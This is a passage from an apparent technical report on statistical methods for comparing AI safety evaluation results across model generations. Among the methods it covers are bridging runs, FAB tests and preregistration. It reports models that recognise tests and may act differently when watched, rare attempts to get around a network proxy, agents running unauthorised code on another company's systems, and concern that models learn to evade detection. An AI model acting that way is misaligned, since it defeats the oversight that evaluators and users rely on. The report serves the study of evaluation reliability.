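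An archived score is the worst case because it is one of the two rates being compared. Suppose the developer can no longer run the old model, so it compares the new model's rate with the old model's archived rate. Each run used 200 prompts, so the standard error of the difference is three points, and the one-sided 5% test flags rises above 4.9 points. Since the old run, the developer has changed the evaluation setting in a way that adds four points to any model's rate. If the new model behaves like the old one, the observed difference varies around four points, and the test flags a rise whenever chance error adds more than 0.9 points, or 0.31 standard errors. This happens 38% of the time.

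A larger sample makes this worse. With 800 prompts per model, the standard error halves, the threshold drops to 2.5 points, and the false-alarm rate rises to 85%. If the same shift affects all 40 evaluations, the developer should expect about 15 false alarms with 200 prompts per model. A Bonferroni correction would reduce that number, but if the chance errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would still be 84% rather than the intended 5%. A four-point shift in the other direction would hide real regressions, and the probability of detecting a six-point rise would fall from 64% to 16%.

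The FDA also considers historical controls more open to bias than concurrent ones, partly because of regression to the mean. If the developer archived the old model's score because it was unusually high, luck probably contributed to it, and a new model of equal ability will tend to look worse.

A linking model can allow for the shift, as Friede and Röver recommend, but the test then loses much of its power. If changes of setting shifted rates by an amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of four points, the total standard error would be √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. A test with a threshold of 8.2 points would have a false-alarm rate of 5% averaged over such shifts, but it would detect a true six-point rise only 33% of the time.

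## How evaluation settings change between model generations

The four-point shift in that example is hypothetical, but developers do change their evaluations between releases, sometimes enough to reverse a comparison. An evaluation setting is everything about a measurement except the model: the prompts, tools, grader, sampling, access and scaffold (the software that runs a model as an agent). A new result may differ from an old one because the model changed, the setting changed, or the model responded differently to being tested.

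### Splitting a difference into its parts

Let *r*(old, A) be the old model's true rate of some behaviour under the old setting, A, and *r*(new, B) the new model's rate under the new setting, B. Then

*r*(new, B) − *r*(old, A) = model effect + setting effect + interaction.

The model effect is *r*(new, A) − *r*(old, A), the difference between the two models under the old setting. The setting effect is *r*(old, B) − *r*(old, A), which is how much the new setting changes the old model's rate. The interaction is the rest of the total change, and it is positive if the new setting raises the new model's rate more than the old model's.

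The Sonnet 5 system card gives all four rates for harmless responses to single harmful requests. Anthropic ran that test with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that the Claude.ai app gives the model:

| | No system prompt | Claude.ai system prompt | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% | +0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | +2.55 |
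| Difference between models (points) | −1.06 | +0.91 | +1.97 |

If the archive held only Sonnet 4.6's result without the system prompt, and the developer tested Sonnet 5 with the prompt, the rate would appear to have risen by 1.49 points. This rise is the sum of a model effect of −1.06, a setting effect of +0.58 and an interaction of +1.97. The interaction is the largest of the three, and the model effect has the opposite sign to the total. Treating the published margins of error as independent gives the interaction a margin of about ±0.24, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

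A bridging run tests the same model under both settings. If the developer reruns Sonnet 4.6 with the system prompt, it learns the setting effect. The remaining 0.91 points are the difference between the models under the new setting, which combines the model effect and the interaction. Running Sonnet 5 without the system prompt would give the model effect but leave the setting effect and the interaction combined. To separate all three parts, the developer needs the rates for both models under both settings.

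For a release decision, the difference under the new setting is often enough, because that setting is closer to how people will use the model. Borrowing from earlier results also requires that the new difference be measured the same way as the earlier ones. If the archive consists of changes measured without a system prompt, the comparable figure for the latest release is −1.06, and adding the +0.91 from the new setting would mix two different quantities.

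Small evaluations can rarely measure an interaction. In the running example, with 200 separate prompts for each of the four combinations, the estimated interaction would have a standard error of 4.2 points. A two-sided test would detect a true interaction of three points only 11% of the time.

All four combinations are also tests, but the developer wants to know how the models differ in ordinary use. A bridging run between two tests cannot measure this if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

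### What developers have changed

One reason to replace an evaluation is that models have become too good at it. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced harder safeguards evaluations because the older ones "were nearing saturation". When nearly every response is acceptable, an evaluation can show little improvement. But scores on the harder prompts aren't directly comparable with earlier scores, so a lower score doesn't indicate a worse model.

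The Sonnet 5 card contains several explicit warnings about comparisons:

| Evaluation | What differed | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations about tracking and surveillance | A substantially revised set of tests | Earlier models' scores "may differ from those published in earlier system cards" |
| Automated behavioural audit | A new investigator model | The change "renders these results incomparable to our prior results on Mythos 5" |
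| Planted instructions in coding tasks | The automated attacker had trained against Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6's rate is "not directly comparable" |

For the first of these, Anthropic reran available older models on the updated tests, which is the more useful half of a bridge between the old and new versions. It couldn't do so for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it had withdrawn after a US export control directive. A developer can therefore lose access to an old model it expected to use as a reference, for reasons unrelated to the evaluation.

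Several parts of the automated audit's setting can change at once. An investigator model probes the target model in about 2,900 sessions, based on some 1,450 scenario descriptions, and a separate judge model scores the transcripts. In the Opus 4.6 card, sessions on a graphical desktop were a pilot. By the Sonnet 5 card, the main audit included a desktop and a coding environment, both with real tools in isolated computers. Some coding sessions contained copies of Anthropic's own code or continued real internal work. Anthropic believes the new investigator made the sessions deeper and more realistic. A better investigator may also find more bad behaviour in an unchanged model, which would look like a regression when compared with the archive.

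In the coding test with planted instructions, the comparison was unequal even when the scenarios were identical, because the attacker had practised on a group of models that included Sonnet 4.6 before Anthropic used it against newer models. With extended thinking on, 12.71% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.31% against Sonnet 5. Some of that gap presumably comes from attacks tailored to the older model. But in the coding scenarios of a separate contest, where the human attackers didn't know which model they faced, the success rate was 3.3% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% against Sonnet 5, so a large improvement is still the best explanation.

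Changing the grader can matter just as much. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) reports attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The first version counted an attack as successful if the model didn't refuse. The second, from November 2026, also required an AI judge to label the response harmful. On the same responses, Gemma 1's attack success rate is 14 points higher than Gemma 2's under the older criterion, but only two points higher under the newer one. An archive that recorded "attack success rate" without the definition would be almost useless for measuring the change from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2.

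### Access and safeguards

The type of access evaluators have to a model can affect results more than any change of prompts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Sonnet 5 succeeded on 52.7% of tasks with its safeguards off and on none with Anthropic's default safeguards on.

The same model name can refer to variants with different safeguards active. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model that share an underlying checkpoint. With the external biological classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused in the same configuration. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Two results labelled "GPT-6.2 Astra, classifiers off" could therefore have very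 different refusal rates.

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, so those evaluations can no longer reveal some behaviours. During evaluations of Sonnet 5, for example, Anthropic's monitoring found rare attempts to get around a network proxy that blocked certain websites, using mirror sites or altered addresses. An offline test gives a model fewer chances to do this successfully, so a lower count in later evaluations could be due entirely to the change in setting. The suspension also limits which models Anthropic can run under both settings for comparison. It can run an old model offline, but it can't run a new one with live internet access while the suspension lasts.

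### Models that recognise tests

When a model says it suspects it is being tested, Anthropic calls this "verbalized evaluation awareness". In the Sonnet 5 audit, it appeared in about 6% of transcripts, significantly more than for earlier models and mostly in the most extreme scenarios. Anthropic says the effects on behaviour have been modest so far, and thinks it unlikely that this awareness significantly undermined the assessment's conclusions.

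The tests a model says it recognises usually distort its measured misbehaviour rate only slightly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the transcripts where it suspects nothing and never misbehaves where it suspects a test. If it recognises 6% of tests, its measured rate falls from 10% to 9.4%, which is negligible beside a standard error of three percentage points. The total distortion may be larger, because a model may also recognise a test without saying so.

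Anthropic looked for silent recognition in two ways. It measured whether patterns in the model's internal activity, associated with being tested or monitored, were stronger in audit transcripts than in real ones. It also asked the model, after each transcript, how likely it was that the session had been an evaluation. Both methods separated fully simulated scenarios from real use. For more realistic scenarios they disagreed:

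| Type of audit scenario | Internal activity separates it from real use? | The model's own rating separates it from real use? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversation and tools | Yes, most clearly | Yes |
| Invented scenario with real tools | To some extent | No |
| Scenario built from a real session | No | Yes |

Neither measure reliably counts how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Internal signals can pick up irrelevant features of a transcript, and asking the model afterwards whether it was being tested raises a question that it may not have considered earlier.

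*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) as showing that GPT-6.2 Astra had more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and takes the similar scores as a sign that safety is getting worse. That would follow if recognising the tests had raised the newer model's scores, but these two findings alone don't establish that it did.

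A dramatic improvement is no easier to interpret. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations ran unauthorised code on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Both models took the same test, so a change in setting doesn't explain the difference. But the result doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would be equally careful in a situation that looked less like a test.

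OpenAI acknowledged a version of this limit six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". According to Transformer, an AI news publication, the outside evaluator Apollo Research made a stronger claim, saying that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", given the model's higher awareness of evaluations.

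### Why recognition is hard to correct for

Suppose a behaviour rises from 10% to 16% in ordinary use, a regression of six points. The old model never recognises the test, but the new one recognises half of the prompts as tests and never shows the behaviour on them. Its measured rate is 8%, so it appears to have improved by two points. The one-sided test from the running example would detect the regression about 1% of the time, instead of 64%. Rerunning the old model wouldn't help, because its 10% is already correct. Evaluators would need to estimate the new model's rate when it doesn't suspect a test.

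Discarding transcripts in which the model mentions a test creates another bias. Suppose an evaluation has 200 prompts, of which 20 are extreme scenarios with a 40% rate of bad behaviour and 180 are ordinary ones with a 5% rate, giving an overall rate of 8.5%. If a new model behaves identically but mentions a test in every extreme scenario, discarding those transcripts lowers its rate to 5%. The apparent improvement comes only from the changed mix of prompts. Restricting both models to the same prompts avoids this, but then the evaluation no longer covers the extreme scenarios.

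More realistic tests are a better remedy, and Anthropic's results suggest that building scenarios from real sessions helps. However, making tests more realistic changes the setting. If bad behaviour then rises, the developer can't easily tell whether the model was hiding it before or has more opportunities to misbehave in the new scenarios. Some dangerous situations also have no real session to copy.

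Evaluators can also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and repeat the evaluation, as Anthropic did in audits of Opus 4.6. This method depends on finding the right representation, and suppressing it could affect other behaviour too. The repeated evaluation is therefore another test in an unusual setting and doesn't directly show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Stated recognition may also become a less reliable measure of whether a model notices tests as training continues. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it is in, and warns that this reasoning may not stay readable in the model's written thoughts. A fall in stated recognition could mean that the model notices fewer tests or that it mentions fewer of the ones it notices.

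In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the independent evaluator METR (2026) concluded that it could become *more* concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. It argued that ordinary pre-deployment evaluations can't determine whether this has happened, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. For empirical Bayes methods, this means that a long record of falling rates can support two incompatible linking models, one in which behaviour is improving and another in which the measurements are getting worse.

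### Generations compared under one setting

Studies that run several models under one setting avoid the setting effect, though not the interaction. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents, testing 11 models with five scaffolds, in 51 combinations, on 212 tasks that each contain a safety risk. In one kind of task, an agent may install a dependency that secretly sends out credentials. Programs inspect files, databases and server records to determine whether harm occurred, so a change of AI judge can't alter the scores between generations.

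Feng and colleagues pair each risky task with a harmless twin that requires the same work, and they calculate safety only on tasks whose twin the agent can complete. This matters when comparing generations, because an older model may avoid harm only because it fails before it can cause any. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 92.0% of the twins but caused harm on 20.9% of the eligible risky tasks. Agents with similar competence often had very different harm rates, and the choice of scaffold affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. Because of this interaction between model and setting, a scaffold effect measured on an old, weak model may be a poor correction for a new, strong one.

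The totals imply four runs of every task in every combination. If those four runs always agreed, the standard error of Opus 4.8's harm rate would be about three points. Comparing two generations on the same tasks would then require a true difference of roughly eight points for 80% power, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their results. The sets of eligible tasks also differ by model. A newer model that completes more twins has harder tasks counted in its safety score, so a fair comparison should use only the tasks that both generations can do. The tasks were calibrated on a small model that was intended to fail, so the absolute rates are specific to this collection.

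Mitra's Gemma study followed one model family for longer. For each model, Mitra ran an evolutionary search for successful attacks across combinations of strategy, text encoding and type of harm. The search was repeated from three random starting points, called seeds. A simpler comparison used 400 fixed prompts instead of a search.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
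| Parameters (billions) | 7 | 9 | 12 | 31 |
| Success rate of evolved attacks | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Standard deviation across seeds (points) | 3.7 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Success rate of fixed prompts | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Safety therefore got worse in the third generation and recovered in the fourth. Mitra does not claim statistical significance, because a permutation test with three seeds per model cannot give a p-value below 0.10. The fixed prompts are more informative. A simple two-sided test comparing Gemma 3 with Gemma 2 on these prompts gives a p-value of about 0.002, if the prompts are independent and the judge is equally accurate for both models. Equal accuracy is doubtful, because a larger judge confirmed only 74% of the harmful labels in a small audit, and the two judges' overall agreement on harm was weak.

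Gemma 3 was the first of these models to handle images, and Mitra suggests this may have disrupted its safety training. Other changes in training could explain the result equally well, and the models also differ in size. The study covers only four generations of one family, which is enough to show that progress need not be steady but too few to estimate how often it reverses.

When Mitra replayed the attacks evolved against one generation on another, only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded. This is a serious problem for any evaluation built from an old model's failures. Attacks evolved against Gemma 2 succeeded on at most 6.7% of attempts against Gemma 3, compared with 19.0% against Gemma 2. A developer who relied on these attacks would have reported an improvement of at least 12 percentage points, while a fresh search for attacks showed a regression of almost 15 points.

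Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much such interactions matter across agent evaluations generally. Their main dataset contains 29,923 runs of 54 models on nine benchmarks, using 13 scaffolds and counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model. They split the variation in success into parts due to models, tasks, scaffolds and their interactions. From these they calculated reliability, the squared correlation between an evaluation's scores and the scores that would result from many similar tasks and scaffolds.

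If σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘₐ the variance of the model-scaffold interaction and *n* the number of scaffolds, then even an unlimited number of tasks from one benchmark can't raise the reliability of a model ranking above

σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₐ/*n*).

When the two variances are equal, the ceiling is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.75 with three. The formula omits any boost a scaffold gives equally to every model, because it doesn't change the ranking.

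Across the 22 benchmarks in the full study, rankings of fixed model and scaffold combinations had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the models themselves had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. For rankings meant to hold across varied agent tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

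These estimates are based on little evidence about scaffolds, because each of the nine main benchmarks used only two or three. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of programming tasks, 24 models and two scaffolds produced 26 combinations, so only two models ran with both. Only those two models allow a direct comparison of the scaffolds on that benchmark, and the rest of the estimate depends on statistical assumptions. The study also measures success at tasks rather than safety, and compares models on a leaderboard rather than successive releases from one developer.

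### Which past results remain informative

None of the three studies tested how well a developer's archive predicts the results of its next safety evaluation when the setting changes, so conclusions about what carries over are inferences from related evidence.

Absolute rates carry over least reliably from one evaluation setting to another. Safeguards lowered one score from 52.7% to zero, and a new success criterion cut Gemma's attack rates by half or more. An old rate should serve as the baseline for a new model only if the setting is the same or a bridging run has measured the effect of the change.

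A past change between model generations is more likely to keep its direction across evaluation settings if the change was large. Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation with both evolved attacks and fixed prompts, and under both success criteria. Sonnet 5 resisted planted instructions better than Sonnet 4.6 in several tests. But a difference of about one point switched sign depending on whether a system prompt was used.

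The direction of the last change does not necessarily predict the next one. Gemma's three changes averaged −3 points, with a standard deviation of 18. Using them as the prior for an evaluation with a standard error of three points gives a *b* of about −0.06, so the FAB test would be almost identical to the ordinary two-sided test, which is sensible given how much the changes varied.

The relative difficulty of eliciting different behaviours probably carries over in part between model generations. Attacks seeking harassment rarely succeeded against any Gemma generation. Cybercrime was the most vulnerable category in the first three generations, with attack success rates of 47% to 83%, but its rate fell to 2% in the fourth. The rate for misinformation jumped from 17% to 80% between the second and third. A developer could reasonably weight its tests by past difficulty, but these reversals are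 a strong reason to keep a minimum weight on every behaviour.

The Gemma results give some reason for caution about borrowing even noise levels from earlier models. Under the same procedure, the standard deviation across seeds was 10.6 points for Gemma 2 and 1.3 for Gemma 3. If the true noise were equal and roughly normal, a gap that wide between two models chosen in advance would occur about 3% of the time. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were six possible pairs to choose from and three seeds per model. Past noise is still useful for roughly estimating how many runs a new evaluation needs, but the Gemma results are another reason to base a moderated t-test on the current release.

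## Planning an analysis that borrows from earlier evaluations

Before testing the new model, a developer has to make most of the choices that keep borrowing valid. In the running example, the developer is about to compare a new model with its predecessor on 40 evaluations. Suppose the developer has results from the last six releases, which give five past changes for each behaviour. All the numbers are again invented.

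### Matching the method to the question

The developer first writes down which changes would matter in each evaluation. In 32 of the 40, including those that measure false reports of finished work and planted faults in code, only a rise matters. The ordinary one-sided test is already the most powerful one for these, so the archive can influence only each test's share of the error budget. A FAB test suits the other eight, where a change in either direction matters. For example, a model that refuses ambiguous medical questions more often becomes less useful, but if it refuses them less often, it may have become careless.

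| What the developer wants to know | Method | What related results supply |
|---|---|---|
| Did this behaviour get worse? | Ordinary one-sided test | The test's weight |
| Did this behaviour change in either direction? | FAB test | *b* and the test's weight |
| Did a graded score change, given only a few runs? | Moderated t-test | The typical noise, from the same release |
| Which changes should the team look at first? | Shrunken estimates | The prior mean and spread |

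The developer also has to decide which archived results are relevant to which test, and similar names are a poor guide. For example, a model that can find errors added to published laboratory protocols has not shown that it can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment (Batalis, 2026, *What Did We Actually Measure?*). A developer who groups both tests under "biology assistance" and gives them a common prior is assuming that their results change together, and should first check that assumption against past changes.

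### Running the predecessor again

A developer that has kept an old model can rerun it under today's conditions, whereas a drug company that borrows from an old trial can seldom treat the same patients again. Running the old and new models side by side under the new setting prevents the error that raised false alarms to 38% in the archived-score example, and it requires no prior. Both models need the same scaffold because, as Anthropic's engineers point out, an evaluation of an agent measures the scaffold and the model together.

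The prompts should also be new. Both models can answer the same prompts, which reduces the standard error, but those prompts should not come from the archive. The developer may have trained on old prompts, and reusing them can make *b* depend on the new result. If the developer has to reuse prompts, it should analyse the scores prompt by prompt. Mandujano Reyes describes a suitable statistical model, with a fixed effect for each AI model and a random effect for each question or cluster of questions. It handles any number of generations at once and is a reasonable starting point for estimating how the comparisons are correlated.

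Archived results are also useful for deciding how many prompts to buy. Miller gives a formula for the number of shared prompts:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² (ω² + σ²ₐ/*K*ₐ + σ²ᵦ/*K*ᵦ) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest change worth detecting, and ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two models' expected scores. The σ² terms measure the randomness of each model's answers, and the *K* terms are the numbers of answers per prompt. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84. With rates near 10%, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores and one answer per prompt, the second bracket is 0.09. Detecting a six-point change then requires about 196 prompts, and detecting a three-point change requires about 785. If the archive is misleading, the study will be the wrong size, but its false-alarm rate will still be 5%.

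### Fixing the plan in advance

Before anyone sees a result from the new model, the developer records the linking model, the value of *b* for each of the eight two-sided tests, and all 40 weights. It should also save the code that computes them. In this example, the ten behaviours that rose most often at past releases get a weight of 3.4 and the other thirty get 0.2.

The plan can include safeguards against a bad prior. The developer could set *b* to zero whenever the archive predicts an improvement, so that past progress never makes a test less sensitive to a regression. The developer could also cap *b* at 1, which would leave at least 25% power against a six-point change in the less expected direction. Neither rule affects the 5% error rate, because both depend only on the archive.

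### Adding a bridging run

Side-by-side runs make the new comparison fair, but the archived results may still reflect a change of setting. Suppose the archive shows that refusals of ambiguous medical questions rose by five points at the last release, when the developer also changed the setting. The developer had tested the older model under the old setting and the predecessor under the new one. The older model is no longer available, so the developer runs the predecessor on 200 fresh prompts under each setting and finds that the new setting adds two points. It subtracts these from the archived rise and uses the remaining three points as the prior mean for the next change.

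The measured shift has its own standard error, which is three points with 200 prompts per setting. Its variance of 9 has to be added to the prior's. The prior variance was already 18, half from noise in the archived change and half from real variation between releases. So

- prior mean: 5 − 2 = 3 points
- τ²: 18 + 9 = 27
- *b* = 2μσ/τ²: 2 × 3 × 3/27 = 0.67.

| How the developer treats the archived rise | μ | τ² | *b* | Power for a six-point rise | Power for a six-point fall |
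|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change of setting | 5 | 18 | 1.67 | 64% | 9% |
| Subtracts the shift as if it were exact | 3 | 18 | 1 | 62% | 25% |
| Subtracts the shift and adds its variance | 3 | 27 | 0.67 | 61% | 35% |

The type I error rate is 5% in every row. Allowing for the bridging run's uncertainty lowers the power to detect a rise by one percentage point and restores ten percentage points of power to detect a fall.

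The developer needs a separate run of the predecessor for the new comparison. If the predecessor's score in the bridging run were also used as the baseline for the new model, a chance error in that score would push *b* and the new result in the same direction and raise the false-alarm rate.

The correction also assumes that the new setting affected the older model as much as the predecessor, which there is some reason to doubt. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI researchers' test agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling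 it the correct or an incorrect objective changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A new setting that makes a test's purpose clearer could therefore affect one generation much more than another, so a cautious developer would increase τ² further.

If the developer introduces the new setting at the current release, all its archived changes were measured under the old setting. The average shift between settings then cancels out of each change, but changes may be larger or smaller under the new setting. The developer has to run two old models under both settings to measure this difference. With 200 prompts in each of the four combinations, its standard error is 4.2 points and its variance is 18. If the corrected mean is still three points, τ² rises to 36 and *b* falls to 0.5.

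### Backtesting the linking model

A developer can check its linking model by using it to predict changes that have already happened. Schorfheide and You (2025), in *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, did this for past experiments, some of them unpublished. They sorted studies of similar effects into groups, set aside one study from each group and predicted its estimate from the others. The variance of each prediction is the sum of the uncertainty about the group's mean, the variation between true effects, and the squared standard error of the study they set aside. If the model is right, 80% prediction intervals should contain about 80% of the estimates they set aside.

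| Studies | Coverage if true effects are assumed identical | Coverage with estimated variation between effects |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology experiments, predicted from two other sites | 64% | 80% |
| Psychology experiments, predicted from five other sites | 71% | 88% |
| Government trials of nudges, first grouping | 38% | 95% |
| Government trials of nudges, second grouping | 42% | 91% |

Intervals based only on standard errors were much too narrow. Adding the variation between effects roughly fixed the psychology predictions but made the nudge intervals too wide. An overly wide prior does little harm in a FAB test, because it makes *b* small and the test close to the ordinary one.

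Schorfheide and You randomly chose which study to set aside, but model releases come in order, so a developer should predict each change only from earlier ones. If the first two changes are needed to start, an archive of five leaves three to predict for each behaviour, or 120 across the 40 evaluations. If the true changes have a mean of one point and a standard deviation of two, the 80% interval for a measured change should be about 1 ± 4.6 points. A developer who ignored the variation in true changes would use 1 ± 3.8 points, which would cover 71% of measured changes.

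Even 120 independent predictions would reveal that mistake only about two times in three. The behaviours in one release may be correlated, in which case the predictions carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Schorfheide and You had the same difficulty with 15 groups of microcredit studies, where coverage ranged from 53% to 73% depending on how the studies were grouped. A backtest of one behaviour, with three predictions, would be almost useless.

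Coverage is also an average, so intervals that are too narrow for sabotage and too wide for refusals could still average 80% coverage. The developer should check such groups separately where it has enough data. It should also check where results fall within their predicted distributions. With 120 predictions, about 24 should land in each fifth. Too many in both outer fifths means the intervals are too narrow, while too many in the top fifth alone means the model keeps underestimating rises.

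Coverage well above 80% can also be a warning. In the earlier example of an archive that kept only significant rises, 80% intervals would contain about 97% of the results because selection had removed most of the variation. If the developer increases τ² until past coverage reaches 80%, it can't count that coverage as evidence for the model. A backtest under the old setting also can't show that the model will still fit under a new one.

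### When borrowing is worth the cost

In a two-sided test with 200 prompts per model, a prior can help at most as much as 34% more data would. That is 68 extra prompts per model, or 136 responses across the two models. If each response costs ten cents to generate and grade, the prior saves at most about $14, which is less than an hour of a statistician's time costs.

The bridging run looks even worse. With *b* at 0.67, the prior helps detect a six-point rise about as much as 24% more data would, or 96 responses, but the bridging run took 400. If the developer had spent those 400 on the new comparison, its power would have risen from 52% to 81% for both rises and falls. A bridging run isn't worth doing just to improve the prior for a test that is cheap to run, though it may still be worthwhile for publishing a consistent trend across generations.

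Weights take almost no effort to apply, but they redistribute power among evaluations more than they add to it. For detecting a nine-point rise, a weight of 3.4 has the same effect on power as adding about 28% more prompts to each of the ten favoured evaluations, while a weight of 0.2 has the same effect as removing about 28% of the prompts from each of the other thirty.

When tests are cheap, the archive may be more useful for choosing which prompts to run. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that uses earlier models' answers to select questions for a new model, aiming for the narrowest confidence interval that still has the right coverage in large samples. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks.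 For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. This is consistent with the limit on one-sided tests, because the history changes which data the developer collects. But both methods estimate a score on a fixed bank of questions and need past answers to those questions, so they can't replace fresh prompts. Ten items may also be too few to detect a three-point change between successive models.

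The calculation is different when each observation is expensive:

- **Long agent runs.** At $300 a run, a test with 50 runs per model could gain the equivalent of 34 more runs, worth about $10,000. In the earlier task with only five paired runs, borrowing information about noise was worth between one and two extra pairs, with no assumption about whether the new model got better or worse.
- **Expert testing.** In an early project on biological risks, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months. Few developers could repeat that for every release.
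- **Trials with people.** For a trial the size of the 153-person biology study, a third more data would mean about 50 more participants, each working for eight weeks.

The FDA similarly notes that Bayesian methods may be especially useful for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to study. Unfortunately, expensive evaluations also tend to have the fewest earlier results to borrow from. A developer with one earlier trial can't estimate τ² from it or backtest anything, so it has to choose a wide prior by judgement and accept a small gain.

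### Reporting both analyses

The developer should publish the standard result beside the borrowed one. Here are three invented results from the release. The borrowed p-value is the p-value (the FAB p-value for the two-sided question) divided by the test's weight. With a family-wise limit of 5%, the p-values in both columns must be below 0.00125.

| Behaviour | Observed rise (points) | Weight | Standard p-value | Borrowed p-value | Significant |
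|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports of finished work | 8.1 | 3.4 | 0.0035 | 0.0010 | Borrowed only |
| Planted faults in code | 9.6 | 0.2 | 0.0007 | 0.0034 | Standard only |
| Refusals of ambiguous medical questions (*b* = 0.67) | 8.4 | 3.4 | 0.0051 | 0.0008 | Borrowed only |

The developer planned to use the analysis that borrows from earlier evaluations as the main one, so the developer can claim the first and third changes. The standard test's detection of the second change doesn't allow the developer to claim that one too. Counting a change whenever either analysis rejects the null hypothesis could raise the family-wise error rate to 10%, unless the developer had assigned half the allowed family-wise error rate to each analysis in advance.

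A safety team should still take a 9.6-point rise in planted faults seriously. The plan should commit the team in advance to a larger rerun with fresh prompts if the two analyses disagree. This result also suggests that the weights were badly chosen, because a behaviour that serious should have had its own reserved share of the budget, whatever earlier evaluations found.

For each comparison, Miller recommends reporting the difference, its standard error, a confidence interval, and the correlation between the models' scores. An analysis that borrows from earlier evaluations should also report the archived results behind the prior, the values of μ, τ² and *b*, the weights, any bridging runs, and the backtest. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations, and the linking model is one of those assumptions. Drug companies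 that borrow earlier data also have to show that it won't bias the results, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*.

The developer should also list every evaluation it ran, including those it abandoned, with the full settings for each. Public records are much less complete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. An outsider who borrowed from such records would often be unable to tell whether scores differed because the model had changed or because the settings had.

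### Flattering archives

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer archives that make regressions harder to detect. Suppose refusals of ambiguous medical questions rise by 6.3 points. If this is the only test, run at the 5% level, the ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.036. If the developer uses only past releases at which refusals fell, it might get a *b* of −1, and the FAB p-value would be 0.15. With a *b* of −2, it would be 0.48. Each test has a 5% false-alarm rate if the developer chose it in advance, so checking that rate would not reveal that the developer had picked a favorable archive. The developer could also hide a regression by giving its test a tiny weight.

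Preregistration makes this harder. The developer deposits the plan, the code and a list of the archived results with a third party before testing the new model. The guide for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, similarly starts with objectives before protocol design. But a date on a document doesn't prove that nobody had already tested the model. The developer could run the evaluations privately, choose the archive that gives the most favourable result, register the plan and run them again. Fresh prompts would not fully prevent this, because the first run would already have shown which behaviours got worse.

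An outside evaluator can close that gap if it sees the logs of every run. It could also withhold the new prompts until the developer has registered its plan, or set *b* and the weights itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and warns that the evaluators' work may achieve little without enough access, resources and influence on decisions.

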